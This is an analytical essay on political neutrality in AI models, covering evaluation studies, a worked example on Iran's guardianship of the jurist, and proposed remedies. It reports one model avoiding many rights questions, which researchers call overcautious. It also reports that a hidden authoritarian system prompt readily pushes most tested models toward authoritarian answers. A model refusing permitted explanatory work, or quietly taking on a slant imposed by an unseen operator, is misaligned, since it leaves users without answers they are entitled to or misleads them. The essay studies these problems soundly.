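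GPT's results are more puzzling, because it came last in the American test and first in the Swedish one. The scoring rules don't explain this, since the Swedish rule was stricter. It required a text to be roughly balanced, whereas the Post counted an answer as presenting both sides if it included a position from each. Length may be part of the explanation, as a model limited to 30 words may give only the answer it rates highest. The topics, the language and the model version also differed. Researchers could separate these possible causes by giving one version of GPT the American questions as essay tasks and the Swedish issues with a 30-word limit.

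Which of the three columns is the right measure of neutrality depends on how the model will be used. Someone choosing a model for a debating club should look at the first, because members will ask for one side at a time. A voter who asks a quick question before an election needs a model that does well on the second.

### Beyond one country's politics

Each test covers mainly the politics of one country. Anthropic says it focused on current American debates and did not assess how Claude handles politics elsewhere. OpenAI took many of its topics from American party platforms and tested in English. It reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but these signs don't show that the biases are equally common there. One of the Post's questions was about *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court decision on campaign spending. The Swedish issues include leaving NATO and moving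 the embassy in Israel, but only as choices for Sweden.

Results may not carry over even between Western democracies. In an earlier American study, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The Swedish researchers adapted their method and found that no party was significantly closer to the models than the others. This could mean that the models adapt to the country, that Swedish parties are further left, or only that differences among eight parties are harder to detect than a difference between two.

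None of these tests covers one-party or clerical rule, and extending them would require deciding which sides count. In American politics the pair is obvious, because two large parties disagree openly and both accept the constitution. In Iran, an evaluator could pair reformists with hardliners, both of whom compete for office within the Islamic Republic, or supporters of clerical rule with people who want to abolish it. A model could get a perfect score on the first pairing without stating the case for a secular state. China has no opposing pair among its legal parties, so the evaluator would have to match the Communist Party with dissidents, exiles or a foreign doctrine, and each choice would make a different answer count as balanced.

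## Where neutrality and faithful representation conflict

Suppose a student asks a model to explain why supporters of the guardianship of the jurist think it is legitimate. The student wants one side's reasons, so giving both sides equal space doesn't quite answer the question. But a model that gives only those reasons may pass on a government's official doctrine unchallenged. The four answers below are invented and shortened.

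- *Refusal.* "I can't discuss political topics."
- *Verdict first.* "The guardianship of the jurist is an undemocratic doctrine that gives one cleric unchecked power. Supporters justify it by claiming that clerics know God's will."
- *For and against.* "For: it provides stability, moral leadership and protection from foreign influence. Against: it limits voters' choices, concentrates power and excludes people of other faiths."
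- *Attributed exposition.* "Supporters who follow Khomeini argue that only God may legislate, and that God's law covers public matters such as taxes and punishment. Every age therefore needs a government to carry it out. Whoever governs must be just and know the law, so the office belongs to a jurist. *Facts:* The Leader picks half of the Guardian Council, which supervises elections to the assembly that can dismiss him. *Criticisms:* The cleric Hossein-Ali Montazeri argued that jurists should supervise the state instead of governing it. Liberal critics object that nobody may rule without the consent of the governed."

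| | Factual accuracy | Recognition by supporters | Equal treatment | Risk of passing on propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing false, nothing explained | None | Equal only if the model also refuses to explain liberal democracy | Low, unless the student turns to a state website instead |
| Verdict first | Two errors | Low | Unequal unless liberal democracy also gets an opening verdict | Low for the Iranian state's claims, higher for its enemies' |
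| For and against | Vague, mostly defensible | Low | Equal in form | Moderate, because it attributes nothing |
| Attributed exposition | High, if the facts are current | Probably high for the exposition | Equal if liberal democracy gets the same three parts | Moderate, because it gives the doctrine's real case |

The entries on recognition are predictions, not test results. The errors in *Verdict first* are easy to miss. "Unchecked" leaves out the Assembly of Experts' formal power to dismiss the Leader, and "God's will" suggests private revelation, whereas Khomeini's argument is about knowledge of the law. *For and against* is balanced, but its reasons for clerical rule would apply equally well to a military government.

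*Attributed exposition* also has a weakness because it includes criticisms the student didn't ask for. Askell and colleagues would allow the model to leave them out. They hold that Claude isn't being deceptive when it answers accurately within a framework whose presumption is clear from context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. The comparison is limited because political systems have power over people, for example through courts, and Askell and colleagues ask for more care when an answer could cause harm. A short, labelled section of facts and criticisms is therefore a reasonable default, and a teacher who wants only the exposition can turn it off.

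### Equal caveats and unequal records

A model that mentions jailed critics whenever it explains Iran's doctrine, but mentions no failings when it explains liberal democracy, treats the two systems unequally. Giving every system the same caveats would remove that inequality but make the accounts less faithful, because a warning about jailed critics would be misleading in an account of Denmark, and a vague remark that "all systems have flaws" would hide the difference between Denmark and Iran.

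A better remedy is to apply the same rule to every country, even though the resulting explanations will differ. For example, a model could mention a government's conduct whenever there is strong evidence of it and it bears directly on a claim in the explanation. Iran would then get more caveats than Denmark because of the Iranian government's conduct.

A defender of Iran could reply that the choice of rule favours one side. A rule about press freedom counts against Iran, while a rule about foreign wars would count against the United States. Comparing each government with its own doctrine can reduce this problem. Khomeini requires the ruler to be just, so credible evidence of unjust punishments is relevant by his own standard. The American doctrine requires the consent of the governed, so it is relevant that the roughly 700,000 residents of Washington, D.C., have no voting member of Congress.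 This comparison isn't enough on its own, because a government whose doctrine promised its subjects nothing would never need a caveat. Some facts, such as killings of protesters, belong in an account of how any government behaves, whatever its doctrine.

Evaluators could test for unequal caveats by comparing countries with similar records. In a hypothetical example, a model mentions jailed critics in 90 percent of its answers about Iran but only 40 percent of its answers about an allied monarchy that jails them just as often. This gap would be evidence of unequal treatment. A gap between Iran and Denmark would not be, because their records differ.

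### When there is no neutral word

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones "where possible", but this may not be possible for the word *legitimate* in the student's question. A liberal considers a government legitimate if the people have authorised it, while a supporter of Khomeini considers it legitimate if God's law authorises it. If an answer uses the word without explaining it, many readers will assume the liberal meaning and find the supporters' argument strangely incomplete.

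"Guardianship" is also a loaded term. Khomeini compares the jurist to the guardian of a minor. Supporters take this as a description of the jurist's duty, while opponents take it as an insult to adult citizens. Calling the system "clerical rule" avoids the insult but leaves out the idea that the jurist has a duty.

A model can sometimes replace a contested word with a description both sides accept, such as "a jurist holds the highest office in the state". This doesn't work for "legitimate", because its meaning is part of the dispute, so the model has to give both meanings and say who uses each. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) defends this approach in general terms, arguing that real conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation and that people may disagree about which facts matter as well as about the facts themselves. Explaining every contested word would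 make an answer unreadable, so a model should explain only those that change the conclusion.

The format of an answer can also favour one side. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a system can produce many outputs and still impose one way of describing the world. It calls this ontological flattening. A list of advantages and disadvantages flattens Khomeini's doctrine in this way, because the format rests on the assumption that people should judge a government by its results. His supporters may welcome good results, but under his argument a jurist would still have to rule even if a secular government produced more growth.

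### When the doctrine contains false claims

Khomeini claimed that representatives in republics pass whatever laws they like. This is false as a general description, since courts in many republics can strike down laws. A faithful account of his argument would repeat this falsehood, but leaving it out would make the argument look more careful than it is.

Attribution helps, but "Khomeini held that republics have no limits on legislation" still leaves a reader who knows little about republics with a false impression. The model should therefore correct the claim, either immediately, which protects readers who stop early, or in the separate section of facts, which keeps the exposition readable. A short answer can instead omit the claim, because the main argument from God's law to rule by jurists doesn't depend on it.

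A model should correct only claims that evidence can settle. "The Twelfth Imam is in hiding" is a religious belief, and correcting it would turn the explanation into a debate about Islam. "Only God may legislate" is a claim about authority. Askell and colleagues' tarot rule covers both statements, because a reader can tell that the model is explaining what believers hold. The rule does not justify leaving the claim about republics uncorrected, because that claim describes institutions outside the religious framework.

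The same rule has to apply to liberal doctrine. A model that corrects Khomeini's history also has to correct the claim, made by some defenders of liberalism, that government began with an original agreement among free people. The philosopher David Hume objected in 1748 that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation.

### Is neutrality impossible?

These difficulties might suggest that no answer can be neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give several arguments for that conclusion in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

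1. Any answer takes some position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger.
2. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
3. The middle of the political spectrum is a position too.
4. Nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.
5. Training text and human feedback contain biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

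The first argument is sound, though which side benefits from silence depends on where the reader is. Refusing to explain the guardianship of the jurist helps the Iranian government in Tehran, where its own account is everywhere, and helps its critics in Texas. The second argument is also right. Giving the student a fair account of Khomeini assumes that people should hear views they may reject, which some of his supporters and opponents would deny. The third argument rules out only the idea that neutrality means taking the midpoint.

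The fourth argument proves less than it seems to, because an evaluator can give a model matched requests and compare the answers without knowing anyone's intentions or what readers will later do. The fifth shows that developers can't guarantee neutrality, but they can still measure and reduce bias.

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up on neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Cartographers similarly can't show the whole globe on a flat map without distortion, but they can measure the distortion and choose a map that preserves what its user needs. An answer can also be more neutral in one respect and less in another, so a single overall score for neutrality would be hard to defend.

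Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The table applies them to the student's question.

| Technique | What happens with the student's question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines | The student learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model gives the date of Iran's constitution instead | The student may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Long answers, and weak claims may look as credible as strong ones |
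| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slant can still influence the student |
| Uniform neutrality | Users in Qom and Texas get the same answer | No adaptation to what each user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model takes on the user's own bias | Users' existing views harden |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's general leanings | The leanings remain |
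| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers or misinformation |

Reflective neutrality is the worst choice for this student, because Khomeini's argument is the same whoever asks about it. Reasonable pluralism comes closest to *Attributed exposition*, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute which views are "reasonable".

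Fisher and colleagues tested several older models on 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and decided in advance that a direct answer was best. GPT-4o gave one 64.6 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8 percent of its answers and avoided the question in 16.7 percent, which they describe as overcautious. The Declaration bases government authority on the will of the people, so a model that treats the whole Declaration as settled rejects Khomeini's premise. The researchers call their preferred responses subjective. A developer may have good reasons to treat human rights as settled, but doing so isn't neutral between the two doctrines.

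### Testing an approximation

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned one approximation into something researchers can measure. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be how much each side of a dispute approves of answer $y$, from 0 to 1. They first keep only the answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. This set, $\mathcal P$, is the Pareto frontier. The most neutral answer is the one in that set with the smallest gap in approval:

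$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal P}\,|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|.$$

Without the first step, a refusal that both sides rate 0.3 could count as the most neutral answer because its ratings are perfectly balanced. The first step excludes it if another answer gets 0.65 from both sides, since the refusal is then not on the frontier.

Stray and colleagues took 200 prompts from Reddit posts on 20 American disputes, such as abortion and gun control. They had 7,434 Americans rate models' answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them. On the rating scale, 0.5 means neither approving nor disapproving, and 0.75 means agreeing with "I approve of this AI response". The table gives average scores for four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4.

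| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced: a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The balanced answer was the most neutral by the study's definition on 60 percent of the issues. Each side approved of it only slightly less than of an answer that agreed with them, although the drop was much larger for conservatives on abortion. Some participants objected to including the other side at all. One wrote that there are "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

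This is good evidence that, at least in American disputes about values, approximate neutrality can be useful even though perfect neutrality is impossible. It doesn't show that the balanced answers were accurate, because both sides could approve of an answer that flattered them equally. Stray and colleagues expect opposing sides to catch each other's errors, but they left factual disputes for later work.

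As it stands, their target also doesn't suit the student's question, because a balanced paragraph for each side would devote half the answer to people the student didn't ask about. A better test would be to ask supporters whether the answer states their reasons correctly, and to ask both supporters and opponents whether its facts are right, since opponents can approve of an accurate account of a view they reject.

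### Conflict instead of neutrality

Buyl and colleagues go further than Fisher and colleagues and question neutrality as a goal. They argue that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology, so a government can use a neutrality requirement against views it dislikes. They draw on the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who defends *agonistic pluralism*, a model of democracy in which people with opposing views compete openly without expecting to reach agreement. On this view, ideological differences among models are healthy, and regulators should prevent a few models from dominating.

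Mouffe distinguishes *antagonism*, a conflict between enemies who deny each other's legitimacy, from *agonism*, a conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to take part. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) explains that agonistic debate can be heated and emotional, provided people uphold that right. By Mouffe's standard, *Verdict first* therefore becomes antagonistic if it treats supporters of clerical rule as people with no reasons worth hearing, whatever its tone.

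Mouffe's theory of agonistic pluralism probably does not cover supporters of Iran's clerical rule. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes adversaries, in Mouffe's sense, as people who "share democratic principles while disagreeing on their interpretation". An Iranian reformist who wants freer elections could qualify. Someone who believes God's law outranks any vote probably doesn't, though some supporters would reply that the system is democratic because its constitution provides for elections. Agonistic pluralism therefore supports creating a range of socialist, liberal and conservative models more strongly than it supports creating a model that advocates clerical rule.

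It still allows explaining clerical rule. A student has to understand a doctrine to decide whether its supporters are adversaries or enemies, and explaining the doctrine doesn't require accepting that it should govern anyone.

### Should a model defend liberal democracy?

Some researchers think models should favor democracy. Loaiza and colleagues call models' alignment with democratic principles a "fundamental requirement" for preserving democratic societies. Someone who agrees could argue that every default contains values, so a developer should choose good ones and be open about the choice. Treating rulers as equally acceptable whether or not citizens can dismiss them also harms the people who can't.

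Askell and colleagues also want Claude to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. They argue that such people have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could do that work instead.

This is a strong reason for a model not to help identify dissidents or plan a coup, but a weaker reason to begin an explanation of Khomeini with a verdict. A model can refuse to write a threatening letter to one of the Leader's critics and still explain accurately why the Leader's supporters think he should rule. Askell and colleagues also warn that, because a model talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

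It is also unclear which values the model would defend. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rights to work and social security as well as free elections. China's government could accept the duty to defend human rights and still put economic rights first. A model that openly defends liberal democracy needs an argument for its own ranking of these rights, and supporters of other systems will reasonably ask for it.

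Loaiza and colleagues measured how models rate press freedom, but they didn't test whether a model that advocates democracy helps preserve it. The best compromise is for the model to explain the political system first and, when asked, evaluate it using a stated definition. If the student then asks whether the system is democratic, the model can answer that it isn't under a definition that requires free competition for the highest office.

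### Many models with declared outlooks

If no single model can satisfy everyone, people could choose among several. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argue for this in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on “Woke AI”*, against both American and European regulators. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots gave biased voting advice. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt reply that Europeans regularly read partisan newspapers, and ask how anyone could measure neutrality without bias. They want regulators to encourage a range of models, including open-source ones, so that no company or authority controls the political content people see.

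The argument is persuasive where people can choose models freely, but less so where a government decides which ones are available. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt themselves mention a Turkish court that partially blocked Grok in July 2025 over insults to President Erdogan and others. Stray and colleagues don't want every model to be neutral, but they also worry about opposing groups that each trust only their own models.

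A model's declared outlook may also not match its answers. In a test by *The Washington Post*, Gab's supposedly conservative chatbot Arya often gave only left-leaning positions. Having models with different outlooks also doesn't ensure that they represent other political systems faithfully. A liberal, a socialist and a nationalist model could all attribute the same generic argument about order to Khomeini.

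### Evidence for the remedies

*Attribution* requires the least compromise, and it prevents a model from presenting "jurists should rule" as its own conclusion. It is unclear how much it protects readers. Researchers could give people the same account of Khomeini's argument with and without attributions, then test what they remember and whether their views changed. If readers remember a claim but forget who made it, attribution alone won't be enough.

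There is better evidence on *disclosure*, but it is discouraging. Jillian Fisher and colleagues cite Fisher's earlier experiment on American partisans and conclude that models can still influence the political decisions of people who know about the bias. They propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's biases by type and source, with separate labels for different countries and languages. A label could help a school choose a model, but it would not make the model's answers to a student's questions about Iran more accurate.

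*User-chosen perspectives* suit people who want to hear a doctrine from the inside. Models can often adopt a requested viewpoint, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that a changed answer isn't evidence that the model represents that viewpoint faithfully. This ability can also be abused. Einwiller and colleagues found that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly increased authoritarian answers, and only two of the 17 models they tested were robust. A teacher can ask for the case a seminary student would make, but a ministry can also give a chatbot that instruction without its users ever seeing it. Readers should therefore choose the perspective themselves, or at least know who chose it, and no choice of perspective should make a model help persecute anyone.

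Using judges from several traditions has the most direct support. Stray and colleagues found that people rated an answer arguing for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, with an average difference of no more than 2 percent. A panel of only seminary teachers, or only liberal academics, could therefore approve a one-sided account without noticing. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* argues that affected communities should also help define the criteria, since judges who can only score answers can't object that the questions are wrong. For the student's question, a mixed panel would need supporters of the current system, clerics who share Montazeri's view and secular Iranians. Evaluators should report each group's scores separately.
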